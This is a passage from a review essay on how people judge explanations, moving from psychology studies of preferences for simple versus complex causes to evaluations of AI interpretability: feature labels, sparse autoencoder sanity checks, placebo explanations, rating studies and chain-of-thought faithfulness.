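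- In the fourth, 253 people read two details about each event. They expected a more complex explanation when one detail was good news and the other bad (5.67) than when both pointed the same way (5.15).

The effects are consistent but fairly small, and the third study only partly supports the hypothesis. Satisfaction in that study rose with complexity even for simple events, which pure matching would not predict. The explanations usually cited one or two causes, but they varied in how much detail their writers gave about each. A reader can therefore prefer few causes and still want a lot of detail about them.

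### Two rules of thumb that pull in opposite directions

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that people prefer both simplicity and complexity, but for different purposes. People take few causes as a sign that an explanation was likely before any evidence came in (its prior probability), and many causes as a sign that it fits the evidence (the evidence would be likely if the explanation were true). Johnson and colleagues call these opponent heuristics.

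Their example is a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or a wing and an engine both failed. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance, independently, the landing system starts out as the favorite by 1,000 to 1. Now suppose that witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine before the crash. If a failed landing system would produce a crash with such smoke only once in 10,000 cases, and the other two failures would always produce it, Bayes' rule gives:

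1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10

The complex explanation is now ten times as likely as the simple one, because its better fit to the evidence outweighs its lower prior probability. In real cases people rarely know these values, so they may guess both from the number of causes.

In the first study, participants read about elves whose symptoms could come from one disease or from two others. They favored the elf with one disease by an average of 2.2 points, on a scale that ran to 5, when asked which kind of elf they would be more likely to pick at random. They favored the elf with two diseases by 1.4 points when asked which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms. The story included no frequencies, only the statement that each disease "can cause" its symptoms.

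If people use complexity to judge how well an explanation fits, complexity should matter less when every cause always produces its effect, because both explanations then fit perfectly. Another study confirmed this. People favored the one-disease explanation by 3.8 points when diseases always caused their symptoms, and by 2.5 to 3 points when they only sometimes did. Johnson and colleagues had chosen the percentages so that both explanations fit about equally well in every version.

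The preference for one cause also varied by topic. In the largest study, with 390 people after exclusions, it was strongest for physical systems, such as ultraviolet waves, and weakest for social ones, such as volleyball teams. Robots, clocks and toys fell in between. But on average, people favored the simple explanation in every category, even for social events with unreliable causes.

The claim that explanations with more causes seem to fit better is less secure than the claim that simpler explanations seem to have a higher prior probability. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) asked 233 people similar questions, and they too gave the simple explanation a higher prior probability. But they thought one disease was more likely to produce both symptoms than two diseases were, by 81% to 66%. In a supplementary study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both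 this result and the opposite one. They traced the difference partly to wording, which affected whether people assumed that symptoms from one disease would occur together.

### When someone states the probabilities

Lombrozo found that most people no longer chose the single-disease explanation once they could read how common the pair of diseases was. Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020) found something similar in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* They asked 221 students at Nagoya University in Japan to rate, from 0% to 100%, how likely it was that a patient had one disease, or two. When an explanation involved two diseases, the text gave the probability of having both. The number of diseases had no reliable effect on the students' estimates.

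The number of the patient's symptoms that the explanation covered did have a large effect. So did a related factor, whether a disease should have caused a symptom that the doctor had been unable to check. In a second experiment, another 211 students first read a neutral definition of simplicity, which did not say that simpler explanations were better. The number of causes now had a small effect, although it was not statistically significant in one of the three versions.

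These students rated each explanation on its own page before reviewing all four together, which may have made simplicity less noticeable than in a direct choice between two. The sample could also matter, since Vrantsidis and Lombrozo cite research in which people from East Asian cultures were more likely to give both a person's character and their situation as causes of behavior.

Telling people the probabilities does not always remove their preference for simple explanations. In the second study of *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, another 233 people read how common each explanation was and how often it would produce the symptoms. Even after an adjustment for those numbers, they rated the simple explanation 13 points higher on a 100-point scale of probability. The gap had been 28 points when people estimated the numbers themselves. The gap in how *satisfying* people found the explanations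 barely changed, from 28 points to 24.

The results probably differ because one task left participants more to work out. In Shimojo and colleagues' experiment, the stated probability more or less gave the answer, since the diseases presumably always caused their symptoms. Participants in the 2022 study had to combine two numbers for each explanation, and simplicity still affected their judgments. The satisfaction ratings suggest that people also like simple explanations for reasons that have little to do with probability, such as ease of reading.

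### What this implies for interpretability outputs

No experiment in this section used a heatmap, a feature label or a circuit, so the following is inference. People are probably most likely to accept an oversimplified explanation of a model's behavior when the explanation gives no probabilities and no sign of what it leaves out, and when they expect the behavior to have a simple cause.

In the loan example, explanation A is that the model refuses people with low incomes, and explanation B is that it also refuses people who have recently moved home. If a tool printed "matches 900 of 1,000 decisions" beside A and "matches 1,000 of 1,000" beside B, a reader could weigh B's closer match against A's simplicity. The numbers should help most if readers are asked which explanation is more likely to be correct, and may have little effect if they are asked which is more satisfying.

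Omissions are harder to deal with, because people who ignore what is missing have no reason to ask whether A covers every refusal. The experiment with named power modes suggests that it would help to state outright what A implies about other applicants: "The model refuses applicants with low incomes and approves everyone else, including people who have just moved home." An auditor could disprove this sentence with a single application. Showing the 100 unexplained refusals should also help, because the students in Nagoya heavily marked down explanations that didn't account for all the symptoms.

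Ignoring the absence of other causes misleads people most when those causes are common. If several mechanisms inside a model usually contribute to its output, an explanation in which only one acts is improbable, just as few clocks have only one fault when each fault affects 80% of them. A reader who compares "this mechanism" with "these two mechanisms" would miss this, because the first phrase leaves out that the other mechanism is inactive.

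Expectations about AI models are the least certain part of the inference, because none of these studies measured them. The closest evidence comes from the robots in Johnson and colleagues' materials. People favored a single cause for such artifacts, though less than for physical systems. Complexity matching suggests that presentation would also matter. A single photograph labeled "Siberian husky" looks like a simple event that needs a simple explanation, while a long conversation in which a model changes its answer might lead readers to expect several causes.

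Under other conditions, people could make the opposite error and prefer an explanation that is too complex. Suppose explanation C lists low income, large debts and a short credit history as the reasons the loan model refuses people, when the model uses only income. The three reasons sound as though they add up, as the reasons for China's population did, so some readers would probably rate C above A.

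## Meaningful-looking patterns in random directions and untrained models

Unlike the experiments on clocks, aliens and elves, research at Google tested how people read interpretability outputs. The researchers showed people the material used to write feature labels and found that people see convincing patterns in directions chosen at random. Later studies used language models instead of human readers and found that labels for untrained models can score about as well as labels for trained ones.

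### How a feature gets its label

Labelling a feature usually takes three steps. The researcher runs a large collection of text through the model and records how active the feature is on each token (a word or part of a word). They then sort the passages by activation and keep the highest-ranked, often the top 20. Finally, a person or a language model looks for what those passages share and writes a short phrase describing it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 50,000 short fragments of web pages, and GPT-4 writes the label after reading five of the top 20.

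Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages, and the 20 that activate it most strongly are all about tenants who are late with the rent. A labeller who sees only those 20 will label the feature something like "late rent payments". Of the other 980 passages, 180 are also about late rent, while 800 are about overdue library books, expired passports and a few things with no obvious connection. The label fits all 20 passages the labeller saw but only 200 of the full 1,000.

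Sorting by strength hides the 800, so even an expert who checked the label against the same 20 passages would find nothing wrong with it. The label still has some value, because a strongly active feature contributes more to the model's internal state than a weakly active one. But readers will assume it describes the whole feature, as with the "Golden Gate Bridge" label.

### One direction, several meanings

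A label can also depend on which text the researcher searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used BERT, a Google language model, to turn each of 624,712 sentences into 768 numbers. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

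The sentences that most activated neuron 221, one of the 768 numbers, showed a different pattern in each dataset. In Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they began with dates and reported events such as a wartime air battle. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had searched only Quora would have labelled the neuron "questions about song meanings", and every example they saw would have supported the label.

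To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared neurons with random directions. They scored each sentence by how far it lay along a direction:

score = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x₇₆₈v₇₆₈

The x's are the sentence's numbers, and the v's define the direction. For a neuron, one v is 1 and the others are 0. A random direction mixes all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, so there is no particular reason to expect it to stand for a concept.

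The researchers then looked at sets of ten sentences, which were either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Two annotators judged each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
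|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, and the top sentences really did resemble each other. That resemblance does not show that the direction represents whatever the sentences share. Annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a visible pattern is no evidence that a neuron is special. The neurons also showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

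The samples were small, and the researchers did the annotating themselves. They asked only whether a pattern was present, so the experiment doesn't test whether people prefer simple labels to complex ones. But it is direct evidence that people can easily find a plausible label for a direction that nobody chose for its meaning.

### Three sources of the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the text collections, the way BERT arranges sentences, and the annotators.

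The first two work together. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to share something. What they share can differ between text collections, which BERT represents differently enough that a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a city are probably in the same neighborhood, so they may all be brick terraces, while those in another city may all be wooden cottages. Someone who saw only the first city might conclude that "north" means "brick terraces".

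The measurements fit this account. The top sentences were closer together for directions with a visible pattern than for directions without one. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the farthest 10%.

Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions. They may have seen different sets of sentences, which could explain part of the gap, but Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that some of the patterns came from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination".

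Some directions did keep their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as each neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance would produce almost none. The researchers therefore recommend testing an interpretation on several collections of text, which would have revealed the problem with the song label for neuron 221.

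### When a language model writes and scores the label

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features or more, too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore have one language model write each label and another use the label to predict when the feature is active. Three kinds of score are common:

- In simulation, the scoring model predicts how active the feature is on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
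- In detection, it picks out the passages in which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

All three resemble forward simulation, with a language model in place of the human participant, so they have right answers. But the result depends on the test passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of detection in which the scoring model must separate the passages that activate the feature most strongly from random ones where it is inactive. The label "late rent payments" would do very well on this test. If the test instead used 50 passages drawn at random from the feature's 1,000 and 50 where it was inactive, a scoring model using the label would identify about 10 of the first 50 and correctly reject the other 50, for an accuracy of about 60%, compared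 with 50% for guessing.

How researchers prepare the passages can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of the small language model GPT-2, taken from the website Neuronpedia. The testing software cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is strongest, so the peak is nearly always the ninth token. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without using the label, gave an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the labels.

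Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the software had marked, and the rule's score falls to 0.880 if the marks in the inactive passages were placed at random. The language models also showed little sign of using the shortcut. When Chen removed it by cutting passages at random points, one scoring model's predictions still correlated with the feature's real activity at 0.331, compared with 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among features. The labels therefore did carry information about their features, even though the stored scores couldn't show it.

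### Labels for untrained models

Shuffling the labels is one way to estimate the score a method would get if there were nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment that tested for the same problem. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity related to social emotions, because the standard statistics of the time did not screen out chance results. The equivalent of the salmon for an AI model is a null model, a random or untrained stand-in for the real one.

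In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this kind on heatmaps. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and drew the heatmaps again. With some methods, the heatmaps hardly changed. They still traced the outlines of objects, as an edge detector would, so they looked reasonable even though the network could no longer recognize anything.

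Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three kinds of null model. They replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size in the first, randomized everything except the vectors that represent individual tokens in the second, and used the model from before training as the third. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and score the labels.

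In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions had lower fuzzing scores than the trained versions. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the scores overlapped. A further control, a trained model that received a new random vector each time the same token appeared, scored close to chance.

The control suggests why untrained models do so well. In a model with fixed random weights, the word "span" enters as the same list of numbers each time, and the weights transform that list consistently. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "span". The label "the word 'span'" is correct and predicts almost perfectly when this feature activates, but it describes the text, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

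Heap and colleagues found a difference that the label scores had missed. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is one token's share of the feature's total activity. A feature that responds only to "span" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests that features there respond to something more abstract than a word. In the random models, it generally stayed low. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average label score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have learned anything from trained models. Given the difference in entropy, they don't claim that the autoencoders learn nothing.

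Van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores for individual features changed considerably when they reworded the labels, whereas simulation and detection scores stayed fairly stable. This sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain the overlap, because Heap and colleagues compared averages over many features, their detection scores showed a similar overlap, and fuzzing did separate the real models from the control.

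The other scores also have weaknesses. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random sample of passages from the same collection, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. The choice of text, sample, labelling model and wording together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder. Automated scores vary with the collection of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had found for human labels.

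### Replies from defenders of sparse autoencoders

Defenders of sparse autoencoders mostly accept the result for untrained models but dispute its implications. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the study, one commenter argues that single-token features, which are the easiest to label, raised the random models' scores, and notes that all three random-model features they found in the study's appendix were of this kind. Another would bet that features from random networks are much worse.

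Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported earlier evidence for this view in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a small model with random weights and also found many single-token features, but they could not find sensible interpretations for the other features. They concluded that a trained model's activations have a richer structure than the text alone would produce. The entropy measurements by Heap and colleagues support the same conclusion.

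In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga blames automated labelling and expects it to improve as language models write more specific descriptions. Better labelling could help trained models by capturing their more abstract features, but it would not lower the score of the label "the word 'span'", which is already correct. A fairer comparison would probably score single-token features separately from the rest.

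These replies in defense of the features may well be right, but the average label score is still not evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomized the model and trained the sparse autoencoder normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, using normally trained models and keeping part of the sparse autoencoder random. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The researchers tested three baselines:

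- With a frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs activate each feature, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the directions.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

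To produce the label scores, GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 features and then used them to sort passages, half of which activated the feature. It sorted 87% or 88% of passages correctly with a soft-frozen decoder (the paper gives both figures) and 90% with the fully trained version. The baselines also did fairly well on other common tests. The table gives results for one sparse autoencoder design on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

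| Version | Share of variation in activations explained | Accuracy at recognizing a concept from one feature | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the concept test. The editing test checks whether changing features can, for example, switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while leaving its answer for the city's language as French.

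Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as matching fully trained sparse autoencoders, which slightly overstates the baselines' performance. Across 30 comparisons, the fully trained versions were reliably better at explaining activations in all 30, at recognizing concepts in 21, and at editing facts in 20.

Calling the soft-frozen baseline "random" is also misleading. Its directions can take the form

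d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it. Training chooses u, so a feature can lean a long way toward something useful and still satisfy the constraint. More importantly, the encoder in this baseline trains freely. The encoder decides when a feature is active, and the label score measures nothing else. The frozen encoder is therefore the harder test for labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

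The soft-frozen decoder result supports the narrower conclusion that a good label score doesn't show that a feature's direction is right. This still matters because researchers use the direction when they turn a feature up or down to change a model's behavior.

### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, setting the total number of features and the number active at a time to match the data.

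In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a good result. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

A sparse autoencoder can do this because its training rewards performance averaged over all activations. The most common features were active in about 1 activation in 16, and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000, so learning one of the most common features helps roughly 20,000 times as often as learning one of the rarest. Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were common. If real models are similar, the missing features would include those for the rare behavior that may interest an investigator most.

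Even when every feature was equally common, three of the four designs recovered almost none of them, though they still explained about 67% of the variation. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features made it harder to rebuild the activations in some other way. Its advantage may not carry over to real models, where versions of TopK with random parts again came close to the fully trained one. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those in real text.

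Label scores can't be tested this way, because artificial activations have no text to describe. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) instead tests them on a real model. Five runs on the same sparse autoencoder gave repeatable scores, averaging 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. This is compatible with the instability that van der Ben and colleagues found, because the scores of individual features can change while the average stays the same. As Chanin notes, a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. The scores also distinguished poorly between similar autoencoders. When Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, scores varied more between and within training runs than between variants.

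### What null models correct

An untrained model can serve as a null model for checking whether a score is evidence about the trained model. If labels for the untrained model score as well as labels for the trained one, the score alone gives no reason to think that training produced the features.

Whether neurons seem especially meaningful depends on the choice of null model. In the BERT experiment, annotators saw patterns in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The neurons were therefore no more meaningful than random directions in BERT's representation space, though a comparison with random sentences alone would have suggested otherwise.

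A label can be accurate without beating the null, like "the word 'span'", and it can beat the null while being incomplete. Suppose an auditor compares the loan model, which refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants, with a stand-in that refuses 400 of them at random. No short rule would predict the stand-in's decisions much better than "it refuses nobody", which is right for 600 applicants. Explanation A (low income only) is right for 900 of the real model's decisions, and explanation B is right for all 1,000. Both easily beat the null, so the auditor couldn't learn from this comparison that A leaves out 100 refusals.

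Beating the null also doesn't show that the model makes much use of a feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a network doesn't necessarily use a feature that is easy to describe in words. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared label scores with how well steering worked, where steering means turning a feature up to change what the model writes. Across 90 sparse autoencoders, the rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that in a pair of autoencoders, the one with the better label score was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared when they selected the features with the largest effects on the model's next word.

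## What ratings of explanations measure, and what they select for

People who rate explanations usually have no right answer to match, unlike language models that score feature labels. A typical questionnaire asks raters how much they agree that an explanation is helpful, complete or satisfying, or that they now understand how the AI works.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued on logical grounds that such ratings can only measure plausibility. Experiments can go further by comparing ratings with other measures, such as how correct the explanation was or how well people could use it. The experiments below used explanations of real or simulated AI systems, so they are closer to interpretability outputs than the puzzles about aliens and clocks.

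### Heatmaps of known correctness

To compare ratings with faithfulness, a researcher has to know how faithful each explanation is, which is rarely possible with a real model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided the problem by simulating the AI. They generated jagged curves of 200 points and added a 30-point-wide bump at a random place on each. The simulated AI put a curve in Class A if the bump pointed up and in Class B if it pointed down. The curves already had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added bump was hard to pick out by eye.

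A heatmap over the curve marked the stretch the AI had used. In one group's heatmaps, the marked stretch matched the bump. For three other groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the marked stretch sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the bump. A correct heatmap didn't reveal the answer, because it showed where the bump was but not which way it pointed.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's classification of 20 curves, learning the answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated the explanations. Guessing would give an accuracy of .500 on the second set.

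| Correctness of heatmap | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was reliably lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. The average for the group that saw fully correct heatmaps combines 23 people who got at least 16 of the 20 curves right with many others who did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right.

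The ratings fell much less than the accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That share was 40% when the heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct. From fully correct to 55% correct heatmaps, people's accuracy above chance fell by 87%, but the share who agreed fell by only 37%. Many of these people had good reason to doubt that they understood the AI, since they had just had 20 rounds of feedback in which their group never did clearly better than chance.

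Baer and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher ratings predicted more accurately. With fully correct heatmaps, they did to some extent, with correlations of .28 to .43 between the five ratings and accuracy. At the other levels of correctness, most of the correlations were close to zero, even at 85%, where some people still predicted very well. Within the fully correct group, the correlations ranged from .21 to .33 among people who scored at least 80%, and from −.15 to .10 among the rest. The five ratings correlated far more strongly with one another, at .65 to .83, so people seem to have based all five on one overall impression.

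These correlations come from exploratory analyses, and splitting a group of 51 leaves few people in each subgroup. If they hold up, ratings are most informative when the explanation is right and the reader has already understood it, but someone running a rating study usually doesn't know whether either is true.

Agreement was higher for the most correct heatmaps than for the least correct ones, so an evaluator using these ratings to compare the two groups would have picked the better heatmaps but badly underestimated how much better they were.

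This experiment varied only the correctness of the heatmaps. Every heatmap marked a single stretch, with the same colors and smoothness, so the results show that faithfulness has a weak effect on ratings, but not whether simplicity has one. Baer and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of real heatmap methods did not separate the two effects, because the methods differed in sparsity and complexity as well as correctness.

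### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers can also test what ratings measure by collecting them for explanations that contain no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, borrowed this idea from a social psychology experiment at a library copy machine. In that experiment, 60% of people let a stranger go first when the stranger gave no reason, 94% when the stranger said they were in a rush, and 93% when the stranger gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

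Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to plan a diet for their mother with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details to calculate her calorie and nutrient needs. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother didn't like salad.

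| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they understood the algorithm after an empty explanation than after a real one. The groups had only ten people each, so this difference means little, and Eiband and colleagues ran no statistical tests. The content of the explanations did affect the reasons people gave for their choices. Those who picked the salad after real explanations cited the app's high stated certainty, while those who picked it after empty ones said they put the algorithm's recommendation above the mother's tastes because they wanted the best result for her.

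Empty or false explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Participants leaned toward their own intuitions, and an explanation may have given them something to disagree with. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a study of 327 people, found that low-fidelity explanations reduced trust in a system of medium accuracy, while high-fidelity ones did not. People may be especially likely to react to a poor explanation when they can compare it with what they know.

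That same knowledge can also lead people to rate a true explanation lower. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested a placebo on a larger scale, but measured choices rather than liking. Their 796 participants compared pairs of models that predict Airbnb prices. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, so the first was more accurate when tested on New York listings. Participants saw a bar chart of each model's most important features, such as the number of bedrooms, and had to pick the more accurate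 model. In the placebo group, the bar lengths were random.

With random bars, people were right 54.8% of the time. With the three real methods, they were right 50.9%, 54.2% and 61.6% of the time, so two of the methods did no better than random bars. People could have beaten a coin toss without using the bars, because the screen also showed each model's error on the example. Picking the model with the lower error was correct in 5 of 10 examples in one version of the task and 6 of 10 in another. The groups shown random bars in those two versions scored 49.5% and 60.2%, about what this shortcut would give.

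Like the untrained models in the previous section, the placebo changes what counts as a good result. Without it, a researcher might have compared the 54.2% with a coin toss and concluded that the method helped people. The number of features in the chart ranged from 1 to 19 and had no detectable effect on people's choices, so there was no sign that shorter explanations helped.

### When people prefer the less useful explanation

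In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people in a practical setting like the explanations that help them most. They used photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

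When people used the AI's advice to make their own decisions, they noticed its errors more often with the photographs, yet they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. In a separate experiment, people who only had to predict the AI's decision trusted and preferred the photographs. The explanations were nearly identical in the two experiments, so the difference presumably came from the task. A rating from one task may therefore not apply to another.

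Buçinca and colleagues suspected from the start that people would favor explanations that took less thought. Readers can simply accept an ingredient list, but with the photographs they have to work out what the plates have in common. The two formats also differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity.

Pay may also affect which explanations raters prefer. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports six experiments that varied the complexity of explanations. People were more satisfied with the kinds of explanation they could get through faster, but the effects on their accuracy were less clear. The paper warns that pay could account for the link between speed and satisfaction, because online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) suggests something similar for a tool that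 explained a credit approval system. The tool was more effective than a simpler version, but satisfaction corresponded poorly with effectiveness. Its users had to choose which questions to ask, and people who are paid to test software may not welcome the extra work. An auditor looking for a fault in a lending model has different incentives, so some of the preference for quick explanations could come from how researchers recruit raters.

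People sometimes perform well with the explanations they prefer. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people directed a simulated car through a city. An AI suggested a direction at each intersection and was wrong about 30% of the time. Participants had learned to recognize bad advice by its explanation, which mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather. Each explanation was a sentence, a heatmap of the street, or a decision tree (a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions).

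People liked the sentences most and the trees least. The sentences were a good choice overall, since they did well on most measures of performance and people accepted less bad advice with them than with heatmaps. The trees took the longest to read but were better for learning from errors, since people using them were less likely to follow one mistake with another.

A follow-up with 60 people compared two ways of choosing each explanation's format. One version of the software used only the participant's stated preferences, and the other balanced those preferences against the participant's past mistakes. With the preference-only version, people accepted more bad advice and took longer routes, but they also gave more positive feedback along the way. A designer who relied on that feedback would have chosen the worse system. Always showing sentences worked about as well as the balanced version,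 but Silva and colleagues knew that only because they had already measured performance.

### Reasoning steps that matter to the model

*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) compared people's judgments with what happens inside a real neural network, which none of the studies above did. It examined chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer. A chain of thought reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, but the model may have reached it some other way.

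To find out how much a step matters, Tutek and colleagues removed its content from the model with unlearning, a form of training that makes the model less likely to produce that content. They then asked the question again, this time without letting the model write out its reasoning, and compared the probability of the original answer before and after:

importance of a step = P(answer, original model) − P(answer, model after unlearning the step)

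If the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the step would score 0.5. A negative score means the model became more confident in its answer without the step. Unlearning did little other damage. Across the four models the researchers tested, answers to unrelated questions from the same collections stayed the same at least 94% of the time.

For a sample of 100 cases, people saw the question, the model's answer and its chain of thought with one step highlighted. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the step supported the answer. These ratings correlated at .15 with the steps' importance, so they accounted for about 2% of the variation in importance. When Tutek and colleagues left out steps with negative importance scores, which often came from questions the model was unsure about, the correlation rose to .27, or about 7% of the variation.

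The raters could have been right despite the low correlation, because they judged whether a step supported the answer, and a step can do that even if the model never relied on it. The measure of importance is also imperfect. A model may have several routes to the same answer, so that unlearning one changes little, and unlearning sometimes fails to remove the targeted information. Such errors would weaken the correlation even if people had a good sense of what the model used. Still, anyone who assumed that the most convincing steps in these chains drove the answer would often have been wrong.

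### Whether raters reward simplicity

The studies above suggest that ratings are only weakly related to faithfulness. The evidence is mixed on whether raters also prefer simpler explanations of AI systems.

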